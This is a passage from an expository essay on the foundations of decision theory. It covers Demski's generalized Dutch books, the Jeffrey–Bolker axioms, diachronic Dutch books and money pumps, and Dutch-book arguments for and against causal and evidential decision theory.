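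Demski assigns values in such gaps by using the surreal numbers, a number system that always has a number between two sets of its numbers when everything in the first is smaller than everything in the second. This gives the difference a numerical value but doesn't give the bookie a matching payment. The printed proof of Theorem 5 has the same difficulty, since it also uses payments very close to the values of the propositions. The theorem therefore needs the extra assumption that money can approximate the value of every proposition as closely as the bookie likes.

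The repair has to let the bookie sell the litigant a victory in court and, in the mirror case, take one back, which is its strangest feature. A reader who thinks it makes sense to bet on a ruling but not to trade for one could accept all of Theorem 4 but nothing beyond it. For that reader, Demski's game would provide probabilities for propositions but no rule connecting them with how much the agent wants the propositions to be true.

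### Consistent agents can be safe

The theorems so far give necessary conditions for avoiding every generalized Dutch book. As Demski points out, they would mean little if no agent could avoid them all. Theorem 6 is supposed to show that some agents can. According to the theorem, if an agent's choices between propositions maximize a value *V*, and *V* satisfies the expected utility law for some Pr that obeys the four probability laws, then the agent can extend its preferences to money and tickets in a way that no bookie can exploit.

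Demski proposes an explicit extension in which the value of a prospect is the value of its proposition, plus the money, plus the value of each ticket. A ticket [*B*, *n*] is worth *n* × Pr(*B*). The trouble is that Pr(*B*) is the probability of *B* when the agent holds no particular fact, yet the formula uses it whatever the agent holds.

An agent that gives rain a probability of 0.6 prices a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't rain at $0.40. The bookie starts the agent with the proposition "it rains" and offers it the ticket for $0.30. According to the formula, the ticket is still worth $0.40, so the agent buys it. The bookie then tests for rain. The test can only come out true, so the ticket can't pay and the agent loses $0.30.

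Using conditional probability fixes the formula. If the agent holds *A*, a ticket [*B*, *n*] should be worth *n* × Pr(*B* given *A*), so the no-rain ticket is worth nothing to an agent that holds "it rains".

With this change, a holding is always worth the average of its possible values after a test, weighted by the probabilities of the answers. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains heavily and is worth $0.30 before a test for rain. After the test, it is worth $0.50 with probability 0.6 and nothing with probability 0.4, and 0.6 × $0.50 = $0.30. Demski's proof relies on this averaging property, but his own formula lacks it.

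Suppose the bookie's offers leave the agent with the same proposition it started with. Each set of answers to the tests is then as likely as it would have been without the trades. The agent accepts a trade only if it values the new holding at least as highly as its current one, so its final holding has at least as high an average value as its starting one. Therefore, if the trades sometimes worsen the result, they must also sometimes improve it.

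If the proposition has changed, the answers may have different probabilities, so the argument needs another step. For the agent to have regret in every play-out, each result of trading must be no better than any possible result of declining, and therefore no better than the average result of declining, which is the value of the starting holding. But the agent trades only if the results of trading average at least that much. So all the results must be equal, and none of the regret is strict.

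The theorem shows only that a safe extension exists. The extension in the proof of Lemma 1 ignores tickets and is not safe.

### Jeffrey's theory with infinitesimals

With the repairs, and if money comes in small enough amounts for the hedges, Theorems 5 and 6 together imply that an agent can extend its preferences over propositions in a way that no bookie can exploit if and only if some probability and some value satisfy the expected utility law and reproduce those preferences. This is Jeffrey's theory, except that the numbers may be infinite or infinitesimal.

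Demski had hoped for a result that departed further from the classical theory. He acknowledged that the extra numbers were not a large generalization and made the result "a little less interesting", but he also called the result "the nicest justification of evidential decision theory that I know of". Evidential decision theory is Jeffrey's theory used as a guide to action, and causal decision theorists reject it.

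Infinitesimals do allow some new agents, such as the candy-bar eater who refuses any risk of death for a second bar. These preferences are more than a boundary case. Zoltan Domotor's *Axiomatization of Jeffrey utilities* (1978) had already given necessary and sufficient conditions for Jeffrey's theory using the real numbers extended with infinitesimals. Demski knew of Domotor's work but thought its central condition only restated what the theory needed.

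### The Jeffrey–Bolker conditions

The usual foundation for Jeffrey's theory is a theorem by the mathematician Ethan Bolker. *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker 1967) sets out when an agent's preferences fit numerical utilities and subjective probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem requires the preferences to be complete, transitive and continuous, and to satisfy averaging and a further condition called impartiality. It also places requirements on the collection of propositions itself.

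| | Jeffrey–Bolker | Demski, with the repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Assumed | Built into the rules of choice |
| Transitivity | Assumed | Money pump |
| Averaging | Assumed | Theorem 3 |
| Impartiality | Assumed | Follows from Theorems 4 and 5 |
| Continuity | Assumed | Not required |
| Propositions | Always divisible further | Any collection closed under "and", "or" and "not" |
| Money and tickets | None | Eight conditions, plus fine enough money |

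Impartiality is the least natural of the conditions. It concerns a way to check whether two propositions are equally probable without asking about probability. Suppose an applicant values Oslo and Madrid at $5 each and Paris at $10. If the applicant is indifferent between "Oslo or Paris" and "Madrid or Paris", then Oslo and Madrid must be equally likely, because pairing Paris with the less likely city would give Paris more weight and make that option worth more. Impartiality requires the check to give the same answer with any third city that isn't also worth $5.

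Jeffrey wrote of this condition, "The axiom is there because we need it", and defended it by the plausibility of what it helps to prove. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains that the condition is unsatisfactory because the method works only if the value of "Oslo or Paris" is a probability-weighted average, which is part of the theory the condition is supposed to establish. He adds that one of Savage's postulates has the same fault.

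The theory can't simply drop impartiality, because averaging alone allows too many kinds of preference, as Bolker explains in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*. He considers the function *J*(*x*, *A*) = *x* × Pr(*A*) − *V*(*A*) × Pr(*A*). For "Paris or Rome" this is 0.4*x* − 3.4, which is zero when *x* is $8.50. The function has two properties. For each *x*, its value for "*A* or *B*" is the sum of its values for *A* and *B* when the two are incompatible, and for each proposition it rises with *x*. Bolker proved that any preferences that satisfy averaging and some continuity conditions come from a function with these two properties, but that function need not have the form of *J*. Impartiality guarantees that it does.

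Averaging does not rule out the cautious applicant, for example. The applicant's function for "Paris or Rome" is 0.3(*x* − 10) + 0.2(*x* − 4) for values of *x* between $4 and $10. This function is additive and increasing, as Bolker requires, but it is zero at $7.60.

Suppose the same applicant gives Oslo a probability of 0.2 and a value of $5. It also gives Lisbon a probability of 0.2 and a value of $8, and Madrid a probability of 0.1 and a value of only $2. It then values "Lisbon or Madrid" at $5, because the possible gain of 0.2 × $3 balances twice the possible shortfall of 0.1 × $3. Adding a third city gives these values:

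| Third city | With Oslo | With "Lisbon or Madrid" |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, worth $10 | $7.14 | $7.14 |
| Rome, worth $4 | $4.50 | $4.67 |

The check with Paris suggests that Oslo and "Lisbon or Madrid" are equally likely, while the check with Rome suggests that they are not. This violates impartiality, which the Jeffrey–Bolker theory assumes, so the theory rules out the applicant's preferences from the start. Demski's game instead rules them out by having the bookie take $0.50 from the applicant. The game doesn't need to assume impartiality because ticket prices measure probability directly, but it relies on the package principle, which serves much the same purpose and is at least as controversial.

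### Propositions without end

Bolker's collection of propositions must be atomless, meaning that every possible proposition divides into more specific ones. For example, "I have the post in Paris" divides into having the post with rain on the first day and having it without, and each of these divides again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an agent could always make the next division with another coin toss. The collection must also be complete, meaning that it contains a disjunction of any set of incompatible propositions, even an infinite set.

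An agent that only has opinions about Paris, Rome and neither does not meet these requirements, but Demski's theory covers it. The agent needs preferences about a rich supply of imaginary tickets instead of rich beliefs. These tickets are gambles, which Jeffrey wanted to avoid. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a later forum post that defends the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, quotes his remark that the theory's main virtue is to make no use of gambles or other causal notions. When Jeffrey's agent considers "Paris or Rome", each city keeps its actual probability. To consider a gamble that sends the applicant to Paris if a coin lands heads, the applicant must imagine a coin with that power. With Demski's tickets, the coin determines only an imaginary payment and does not affect the applicant's actual prospects.

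Atomlessness also gives the Jeffrey–Bolker theory a different answer to the problem of the pointer on the dial. An atomless collection cannot contain a proposition that describes just one possible world, and Bolker leaves out anything the agent gives probability zero. The theory can therefore omit single points on the dial. Demski includes them and gives them infinitesimal probabilities.

Broome shows that the ban on zero probabilities in Bolker's system comes from its averaging condition, which is stricter than the one in Theorem 3. If Bergen is better than Athens, the value of "Athens or Bergen" must be strictly between the two. If Athens had zero probability, "Athens or Bergen" would be exactly as good as Bergen, which violates this condition.

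Demski's rules support the stricter condition too. Suppose the traveller values both Bergen and "Athens or Bergen" at $3. The bookie starts the traveller with Bergen, exchanges it for "Athens or Bergen" at no charge, and tests "Athens". The traveller loses $1 if the test shows Athens and nothing if it shows Bergen, which is enough for a generalized Dutch book. If the traveller instead values "Athens or Bergen" the same as Athens, the hedge from the repaired Theorem 5 gives one, because regularity gives Bergen some weight.

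Broome notes that, for a similar reason, averaging rules out infinite values in the Jeffrey–Bolker theory. If a proposition had the value ∞, any real chance of it would also be worth ∞, so mixing it with something worse would not lower the value. A value of 1/ε avoids this problem, because a half chance of it and a half chance of nothing are together worth 1/(2ε), which is still infinite but only half as large.

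### One ranking, several probabilities

Unlike Savage's postulates, Bolker's do not determine a single probability function, and the functions that fit the same ranking of propositions can differ greatly. Suppose a third litigant gives winning and losing a probability of 1/2 each and values them at $6 and −$6. Her ranking fits equally well with a probability of 3/4 for winning, a value of $4 for winning and a value of −$12 for losing. The average is still $0, since 3/4 × $4 = 1/4 × $12.

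The change also works for all her other propositions, as long as each is worth more than −$12. Each value *V* becomes 12*V*/(12 + *V*), and each probability is multiplied by (12 + *V*)/12. The order of the values stays the same and the expected utility law still holds. In one version she thinks she is as likely to win the ruling as to lose it, and in the other she thinks she is three times as likely to win. According to Broome, the ambiguity disappears only if her values have no upper or lower limit.

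Some philosophers don't mind this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites James Joyce, who argues that we shouldn't expect reasonable conditions on preferences to reveal a person's exact beliefs, and that separate conditions on belief can supply what preferences leave out. Economists who want to infer beliefs from choices have been less happy with it.

Demski's bookie can ask the litigant for the price of a ticket that pays $1 if she wins. She will say $0.50 or $0.75, and her answer determines the probability she assigns to winning. But the ticket is imaginary, and her ranking of real propositions doesn't tell her which answer to give. By the repaired Theorem 6, either price keeps her safe from every generalized Dutch book, provided her values in money match the price she chooses.

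## Offers made at different times

Demski's bookie makes every offer before the first test. If it could also trade afterwards, it could buy something from the agent and later sell it back at a higher price. This works against an agent that will value the same thing differently at two times, even if its prices at each time obey all four laws of probability.

An agent's valuation can change because it has learned something, because a draw has settled part of a gamble, or because it has started making up its mind.

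### A price that rises with the rain

The agent in the partial-test example values a $1 ticket on rain at $0.60 and a $1 ticket on heavy rain at $0.30. After learning that it is raining, the agent will value the heavy-rain ticket at $0.70 instead of $0.50. This agent loses money if the bookie can trade both before and after the test.

The philosopher David Lewis devised the strategy, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out for an agent whose later price is too low. This agent's later price is too high, so each bet runs in the opposite direction:

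1. The agent sells the bookie a $1 ticket on heavy rain for $0.50, and will refund the money if it doesn't rain.
2. The agent pays $0.06 for a ticket that pays $0.10 if it rains.
3. The bookie tests whether it rains.
4. If it does, the agent buys the heavy-rain ticket back for $0.70.

The agent considers each trade fair when it makes it.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-rain ticket sold | +$0.50 | $0.00 |
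| Rain ticket, minus its price | +$0.04 | −$0.06 |
| Heavy-rain ticket bought back | −$0.70 | No trade |
| Total | −$0.16 | −$0.06 |

The bookie never has to find out whether the rain is heavy, because by then neither side owes the other anything on it.

Without the small rain ticket, the agent would lose $0.20 if it rained and break even if it didn't. Demski's definition would already count that as a generalized Dutch book, but the rain ticket makes the agent lose in both cases. Lewis's version uses a larger rain ticket, which here would cost $0.12 and pay $0.20, so the agent would lose $0.12 either way.

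Instead of the refundable ticket, the agent could sell an ordinary heavy-rain ticket for $0.30 and, for $0.20, a ticket that pays $0.50 if it stays dry. Together these have the same results, so the strategy relies on the package principle too.

An agent that conditionalizes values the heavy-rain ticket at $0.50 after rain, so it loses nothing by buying the ticket back at that price. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Skyrms proved in 1987 that conditionalizing protects an agent from strategies of this kind.

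### Plans and changes of mind

The bookie has to know in advance which way the price will move. If the agent's price had fallen to $0.30 after rain, the agent would have bought the ticket back for less than it received and finished $0.24 ahead.

Bas van Fraassen concluded that the strategy works only against an agent committed beforehand to a particular departure from conditionalization. Someone who changes their mind when the rain starts, without having planned to, is safe because nobody could have known which bets to place. The argument therefore supports a rule about planning to change one's beliefs, which is narrower than a rule about changing them.

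The agent doesn't have to be certain that it will follow the plan. Suppose it thinks that, if it rains, there is a 0.9 chance that its price will move to $0.70, and it doesn't regard the move as evidence about how heavy the rain is. The bookie can make each bet depend on "it rains and the price moves to $0.70", which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The agent then loses about $0.15 if this happens and about $0.05 otherwise.

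This agent violates Reflection, the principle that your probability for *A*, given that you will later give *A* a probability of *r*, should be *r*. Van Fraassen showed in 1984 that a bookie can exploit anyone who violates this principle.

The principle is controversial because someone whose present opinion is exactly right can be open to the same kind of book as the agent who plans to overreact to rain. Suppose a guest at a party knows that after four drinks they will be 90 per cent confident of winning at darts, but that they win only half the time in that condition. A bookie could buy a ticket on the game from the guest now, at a price that reflects the even chance, and sell it back at $0.90 after the fourth drink.

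### What conditionalizing doesn't protect against

Conditionalizing can lead to a sure loss if the possible pieces of evidence overlap, as J. Dmitri Gallow showed in 2019. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be red, white or blue. An assistant looks at it and truthfully says either "it isn't red" or "it isn't blue". Either statement rules out one colour, so an agent who conditionalizes raises its probability for white from 1/3 to 1/2. The bookie can buy a $6 ticket on white from the agent for $2 before the announcement and sell it back for $3 afterwards.

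In this example, the agent can avoid the loss by conditionalizing on the assistant having made the statement. If the ball is white, the assistant could have made either statement. Assuming the assistant would have chosen at random, hearing "it isn't red" leaves the probability of white at 1/3. But Gallow thinks people may sometimes learn from evidence that can't be divided into separate possibilities like this. One response is to restrict the rule to cases where exactly one of the possible pieces of evidence will be true. Demski's tests always meet this condition, because a proposition is either true or false.

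His tests also give definite answers, while people often learn something without becoming certain of it. A glimpse through a dirty window might raise the agent's probability of rain only from 0.60 to 0.80. Jeffrey proposed that the agent then keep its conditional probabilities and reweight them, which would make the probability of heavy rain 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40. In 1980, Armendt constructed a Dutch book against anyone who plans to follow a different rule. Like Lewis's, it doesn't apply to someone who had no plan.

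Catonini and Lanzani (2022), in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, study agents who are wrong about how likely each piece of evidence would be in different states of the world. No series of bets can guarantee such an agent a loss as long as it updates its previous beliefs by Bayes' rule. Catonini and Lanzani therefore define a weaker kind of book, in which the agent loses on average in every state of the world.

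In one example, a man is looking for fireworks that could be at the square, the marina or the park. He takes the first bus that comes, and its destination is unrelated to where the fireworks are. If he finds none at the marina, he becomes convinced that they are at the square and bets on it. If he found none at the park, he would bet on the marina, and if he found none at the square, he would bet on the park. Each bet wins him 9 if he is right and loses him 10 if the fireworks are at the third location.

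Suppose the fireworks are at the square. If he went to the marina, he wins 9, and if he went to the park, he loses 10. He is equally likely to have gone to either, so he loses 0.5 on average. His average loss is the same wherever the fireworks are, although he may win on any particular night.

### A trade before the draw and another after it

Lewis's strategy exploits a change in the agent's opinion about heavy rain. A bookie can also exploit an agent whose ranking of gambles never changes, if the ranking violates the independence condition.

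Suppose someone prefers $100 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $140, but prefers a 20 per cent chance of $140 to a 25 per cent chance of $100. Many people find rankings like this natural, and the economist Maurice Allais made them famous. These preferences violate independence because the second choice is the first with a 3/4 chance of nothing mixed into both options, which reduces the certain $100 to a 25 per cent chance and the 80 per cent chance of $140 to 20 per cent. No utilities fit both preferences. If $0 has a utility of zero, the first preference implies that $100 has more than 0.8 times the utility of $140, and the second implies that it has less.

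The bookie starts this person with a ticket for a draw that has a 1/4 chance of success and a prize of $100. Before the draw, the bookie offers to change the prize to an 80 per cent chance of $140 for a $1 fee. If the draw succeeds, the bookie offers to change the prize back to $100 for another $1. The example assumes that the person prefers each change strongly enough to pay the fee.

| Draw | Before the last trade | After the last trade | Without any trades | Difference |
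|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | −$1 | No trade | $0 | −$1 |
| Succeeds | An 80% chance of $140, minus $1 | $98 | $100 | −$2 |

Armstrong's *Money pumping* calls this a weak money pump. The trades lead back to what the agent would have had without trading, but the draw has taken place, so the bookie needs a new ticket before it can repeat them. In a strong money pump, such as the corrupt dean's, everyone returns to the same position with every lottery still undrawn, so the scheme can start again at once. Armstrong links transitivity with immunity to strong pumps, and independence with immunity to weak ones.

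### Armstrong's proof

Armstrong first restates independence so that both branches of a gamble can change at once. Let *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C* be a gamble that gives *A* with probability *p* and *C* otherwise. Under his condition, "Independence II", if this gamble is better than *pB* + (1 − *p*)*D*, then *A* is better than *B* or *C* is better than *D*.

In the Allais example, *p* is 1/4, *A* is the 80 per cent chance of $140, *B* is $100, and *C* and *D* are both nothing. The gamble with *A* is better than the gamble with *B*, although neither branch is better, so the preferences violate the condition. Armstrong's general strategy against any such agent has four steps:

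1. Start the agent with *pB* + (1 − *p*)*D*.
2. Before the draw, offer a binding contract that will replace *B* with *A* and *D* with *C*. The agent strictly prefers the new gamble, so it pays a small fee.
3. Hold the draw. The agent now has either *A* or *C*.
4. Offer to exchange *A* for *B*, or *C* for *D*. The agent considers the exchange at least as good as keeping what it has, so it accepts.

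The agent ends with what it would have had anyway, minus the fee.

The second half of the proof concerns an agent that satisfies Independence II and trades its gamble for one it strictly prefers. The new gamble must then be better in at least one branch. (The printed proof swaps the letters at this point.) If the draw leads to that branch, the agent has something better than it would have had without the trade. If its preferences are transitive, no series of trades it would accept can undo that improvement, so the bookie can't be sure of winning.

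This half covers only agents that strictly prefer the first trade. An agent might instead be indifferent before the draw and pay to trade back after it. Armstrong originally also assumed continuity, then added that his results didn't need it. In a comment, he allowed that the converse might be false without continuity. The following example, which isn't from his post, shows that it is false.

Suppose a traveller prefers Paris to Rome and Rome to staying home, but regards any gamble with more than one of these as a possible outcome as exactly as good as Rome. These preferences are transitive and satisfy Independence II. The bookie gives the traveller a coin toss that yields Paris on heads and Rome on tails, then exchanges it, at no charge, for one that yields Rome on heads and home on tails. After the toss, the traveller will pay to exchange Rome for Paris if it lands heads, or home for Rome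 if it lands tails. Either way, the traveller has paid to get what the first gamble would have given.

The usual independence condition excludes this traveller because it requires strict preferences to remain strict under mixing. Someone who prefers Paris to Rome must also prefer a 50% chance of each to Rome for certain. The second half of the proof works if this condition replaces Independence II. The first half is correct as it stands, so an agent that violates Independence II is open to a weak money pump whether or not its preferences are continuous.

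The agent with Allais preferences could say that the second dollar was worth paying because it bought relief from uncertainty. Armstrong accepted that this might be a fair description, but he thought most people would see the trade as a service when they paid for it and as a money pump afterwards, especially if it kept happening. He also pointed out that an agent could anticipate the second offer and refuse the first.

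### Causal and evidential expectations

In the third kind of book, the agent's valuation changes because of how it thinks about its own choice. Whether this can happen depends on the agent's decision theory.

The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a very reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes.

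Evidential decision theory evaluates an action *a* by the agent's expected utility given that it takes that action, written E(*U* | *a*), where *U* is the agent's utility. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that it contains the million, so the theory recommends taking only that box.

Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it would bring about, written E(*U* | do(*a*)). The agent keeps its current beliefs about anything its action can't affect. The money is already in the box or it isn't, and either way the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, so the theory recommends taking both.

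### A contract on the agent's own choice

Demski argued that a bookie can exploit an agent whose causal and evidential expectations differ. In the 2020 revision of the argument, the bookie sells the agent a contract about the agent's own action before the agent decides, then buys it back for less while the agent is deciding.

In one example, a predictor has put $10 in one of two boxes, left or right, choosing the one she expected the agent not to take. She is right 90 per cent of the time. The agent will take one box and considers itself equally likely to take either.

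By causal reasoning, each box has an even chance of containing the money, so taking the left one is worth $5. By evidential reasoning, the left box is probably empty if the agent takes it, so taking it is worth only $1.

The bookie offers a contract that takes effect only if the agent takes the left box. The agent then receives $5 if the box is empty and owes $5 if it is full.

| | Chance that the left box is empty, if the agent takes it | Value of the contract | Bookie's offer |
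|---|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 0.9 | 0.5 × (0.9 × $5 − 0.1 × $5) = $2 | Sells it for $1.00 |
| Deciding, and considering the left box | 0.5 | 0.5 × $5 − 0.5 × $5 = $0 | Buys it for $0.50 |
| Deciding, and considering the right box | Irrelevant | $0 | Buys it for $0.50 |

Before deciding, the agent treats its choice like any other uncertain event and bets using ordinary conditional probability. The contract seems to be worth $2, so the agent buys it for $1. When it chooses, it can take either box and either keep or sell the contract, which gives it four options. Causal decision theory evaluates all four using the even chance, so selling the contract looks better than keeping it, whichever box the agent takes. The agent has then bought the contract for $1 and sold it for $0.50, and it gets the same box it would have taken anyway.

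An evidential agent that was considering the left box would still value the contract at $4, so it wouldn't sell it for $0.50.

The same method works for any action *a* with a positive probability and two different expectations. When the agent takes *a*, the contract pays the causal expectation minus *U* if that expectation is the higher of the two, and *U* minus the causal expectation if it is the lower. By causal reasoning, the contract is worth zero at the moment of choice. The bookie sells it for 2*d*, with *d* small enough that the agent accepts, and buys it back for *d*.

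The bookie doesn't know what the predictor did or which box the agent will take. One might object that, between the two offers, the agent learns what it is about to do. Demski answered that the agent has observed nothing new when it considers an action it may not take. Even if it had learned something, an agent that was going to sell the contract back regardless of what it learned shouldn't have bought the contract.

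### Bets that change the decision

Demski's first version, *Dutch-Booking CDT*, reverses the order of the offers. A traveller in Damascus must stay or run, and Death is probably waiting wherever the traveller goes. By causal reasoning, the traveller has an even chance of survival, so as part of the choice the traveller pays 1 unit for a bet that pays 3 units on survival. After choosing, the traveller expects to die and sells the bet back for 0.5 units.

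A commenter, Diffractor, objected that adding a bet can change the decision. Suppose an agent values the left path at 0 and the right path at −10. It would almost never go right unless a cosmic ray had disrupted its thinking, which would lower its payoff by another 1,000. Going right is therefore very bad by evidential reasoning but only slightly bad by causal reasoning. To profit from this difference, the bookie would have to offer a bet attractive enough to make the agent go right. But the agent would then have a good reason to go right, so doing so would no longer suggest that a cosmic ray had hit it.

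Demski replied by moving the first bet to before the decision and making the stakes tiny. The revised argument keeps this order and uses a contract that, during the decision, is worth nothing by causal reasoning, so holding it gives the agent no reason to switch actions. The argument still assumes that buying the contract doesn't change the probabilities of the actions, much as traditional Dutch books assume that a bet on rain doesn't affect the weather.

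### Actions with no chance of happening

If the agent were certain to take the right box, a contract on the left box would be worth nothing to it from the start, and the bookie couldn't sell the contract. For a given difference between the two expectations, the amount the bookie can extract is proportional to the probability of the action.

This limits what the argument can show about Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist who is certain to take both boxes gives taking one box a probability of zero, so no contract on that action has a price. Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about the value of taking one box but agree about the value of taking both.

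Demski was willing to assume that agents sometimes act at random to explore their options, which would give every action a nonzero probability. But these random slips may not guarantee a loss. Suppose the agent decides to take both boxes and sell the contract, but slips and takes one box without selling. It then still has the contract in the only case where the contract can pay.

The bookie can't guarantee a profit from such an agent. Demski replied that a decision theory is supposed to advise all kinds of agents, including those that don't always follow it, and that causal decision theory still recommends selling the contract whichever action the agent takes. The argument is then an objection to the theory's advice rather than to the agent.

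### Two boxes for a dollar each

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) give a different argument, in which a seller offers two boxes for $1 each instead of buying and selling a contract. The buyer may take one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't take. Her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time.

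The box the buyer takes contains the $3 only when the seller predicted wrongly, so the buyer's average result is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends buying nothing. But the seller can't have predicted that the buyer would take both boxes, so at least one box contains money. A buyer who reasons causally must therefore give one box at least an even chance of being full, and buying it seems to be worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

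This loss is only an average, so Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier choice to make it certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will put the boxes on sale on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer, a causal decision theorist, knows that without the cancellation they will buy a box on Tuesday. On Monday they still treat that purchase as an ordinary future event, with an expected result of −$0.25. Paying $0.20 is better than that, so the buyer pays and is certain to lose $0.20, even though refusing both offers would have cost nothing.

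This buyer's foresight leads them to pay on Monday, so it doesn't protect them. The seller doesn't need any special knowledge. An outside predictor could fill the boxes and hand them over closed, so the seller would know no more about their contents than the buyer.

### Replies from causal decision theorists

The seller doesn't need to predict the buyer very accurately. Suppose her predictions are right only 55 per cent of the time and she uses $2.10 instead of $3. By causal reasoning, one of the boxes still seems to be worth at least $1.05, but the box the buyer takes is worth 0.45 × $2.10, or about $0.95, on average. A causal decision theorist could deny that anyone can predict them, but if the buyer is a computer program, the seller might read its code.

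Tossing a coin would make the buyer's choice unpredictable, but orthodox causal decision theory never requires a toss, because it never ranks tossing above both of the boxes. The seller could also empty the boxes if she saw the buyer take out a coin.

Another defence is that the payment on Monday is acceptable. Causal decision theorists already admit that their recommendations change over time. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem has studied them, they would pay to commit to taking one box, but afterwards they would take both. Evidential decision theorists have a similar problem when both boxes are transparent. They would pay to commit to taking one box before looking, but would take both after seeing the contents.

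Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that such changes needn't be irrational. In each of these cases, an intervening event explains the change: the predictor makes her observation, or the agent sees the money. No such event happens between Monday and Tuesday, and the buyer's view changes only because Tuesday's choice has become the present one.

One possible change to the theory is to allow only choices that would still look best to someone who knew they were going to make them. None of the three options on Tuesday meets this condition. A buyer who expected to take one box would rather have the other, and a buyer who expected to take neither would think both were full and want to buy one. A second possible change is to choose a whole plan on Monday and then stick to it. This avoids the $0.20 payment, but it doesn't help a buyer who faces only Tuesday's offer.

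The most promising change they describe is to let the buyer use several probability distributions and judge each option by the one that is worst for it. The left box is probably empty under one distribution and the right box under another, so the buyer takes neither. This buyer would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Wolfgang Schwarz defends causal decision theory against a similar book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. An agent can press a button, which costs $1 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to press it and pays $1 otherwise. The agent can then bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. An agent that presses the button and takes the bet loses $0.50 whether or not the prediction was right.

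Schwarz replies in *A dutch book against CDT?* that a causal decision theorist needn't press the button. As the agent deliberates, its view of what it will do changes its view of what the predictor expected. It should keep deliberating until these changes no longer give it a reason to change its mind. An agent that considers both stages together has three such stable states: pressing (with an expected result of −$0.50), not pressing ($0.50) and complete indecision ($0). Schwarz thinks a causal decision theorist should settle on the best one, which means not pressing the button and winning the bet. On a more permissive version of the theory, an agent may settle on any stable state, so it might press the button. Schwarz argues that even then, pressing may not really be stable.

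This defence doesn't help the agent with the $10 box and the contract. If it leans towards the left box, the right box looks better, and vice versa. The only stable state is an even chance of taking either, and there it sells the contract at a loss.

### A game in which evidential theory does worse

Critics of causal decision theory have long complained that its followers end up poorer on average in Newcomb's problem. Weatherson (2024) responds in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* with a game in which an evidential player ends up poorer instead.

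A coin lands heads or tails, and only the player sees it. The player announces "up" or "down", and an opponent then guesses how the coin landed. The opponent is excellent at predicting the player's strategy, meaning what the player would announce after heads and after tails. The player's payoffs are as follows:

| Coin | Announcement | Opponent guesses heads | Opponent guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
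| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone should announce "up". After tails, an evidential player expects the opponent to have predicted whatever the player does. If the player always announces "up", the opponent learns nothing and guesses at random, so "up" is worth (40 + 28) ÷ 2 = 34 after tails. If the player announces "down" after tails, the opponent correctly guesses tails, and the player gets 44. The evidential player therefore announces "down" after tails, and earns 40 after heads and 44 after tails, or 42 on average.

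In Gallow's version of causal decision theory, the player adds up what each announcement would earn under the two possible predictions. After tails, "up" earns 34 or 40 and "down" earns 22 or 44, so "up" has the higher total. A player who always announces "up" never reveals how the coin landed, and earns (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) ÷ 4 = 127 on average.

Most of the difference comes from the 400, which is irrelevant to the choice after tails. If it were less than 60, the evidential player would do better, although both players would make the same choices. Weatherson concludes that evidential decision theorists can't use average earnings to decide between the two theories. He doesn't claim that the game refutes evidential decision theory. Other versions of causal decision theory give different advice after tails, so the comparison doesn't favour all of them.

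The evidential player in this game never earns less than 40 and never pays for anything, so the game isn't a Dutch book. Oesterheld and Conitzer had already distinguished earning less than someone else, which can happen under any theory, from voluntarily losing money, as their buyer does on Monday. Weatherson's example weakens the argument from average earnings but doesn't address the argument from voluntary losses.

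A case Ian Wells published in 2019 is closer, because the evidential player pays in the first round to restrict their own choice in the second. Ahmed objected that the comparison is unfair, since the players know which theory they will each use later and so begin with different evidence. Weatherson replies that the same is true of Newcomb's problem, where causal decision theorists expect to find the opaque box empty and evidential decision theorists expect to find it full.

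There are also Dutch books against some evidential decision theorists. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, an experimenter wakes someone once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing the memory of the first waking. "Halfers" think the sleeper, on waking, should give heads a probability of 1/2, and "thirders" think it should be 1/3. Hitchcock described a book against causal halfers in 2004, and Briggs described one against evidential thirders in 2010. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) adds one against causal thirders, in a generalized version of the problem. Together, these books would guarantee a loss for a causal decision theorist who gives either answer, but for an evidential decision theorist only if the answer is 1/3.

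## Whether an agent would accept every offer

In Demski's game, the agent takes every trade it likes. Demski admitted near the end of *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* that this is strange. The agent has to "forget" its earlier choices and consider only the current offer. He thought critics had a strong case that such an agent never gets to understand the game it is playing.

The restriction comes from the rule that the agent's choice depends only on the prospects currently on offer. The rule excludes memory, so the agent can't refuse a trade because of what it gave up earlier. It also makes the agent myopic, so it judges each offer as if it were the only one it will ever get. An agent with foresight or memory can defeat some of the bookie's strategies, but not all.

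### An academic who looks ahead

Suppose the academic learns the corrupt dean's whole plan in advance. The dean will propose up to three trades at $20 each, and will stop as soon as the academic refuses one. The academic can then reason by backward induction, working out the last choice first and using that answer to decide the earlier ones.

1. At the third trade, the academic would hold the associate professorship, having paid $40. The academic would rather have the full professorship and have paid $60, and so would accept.
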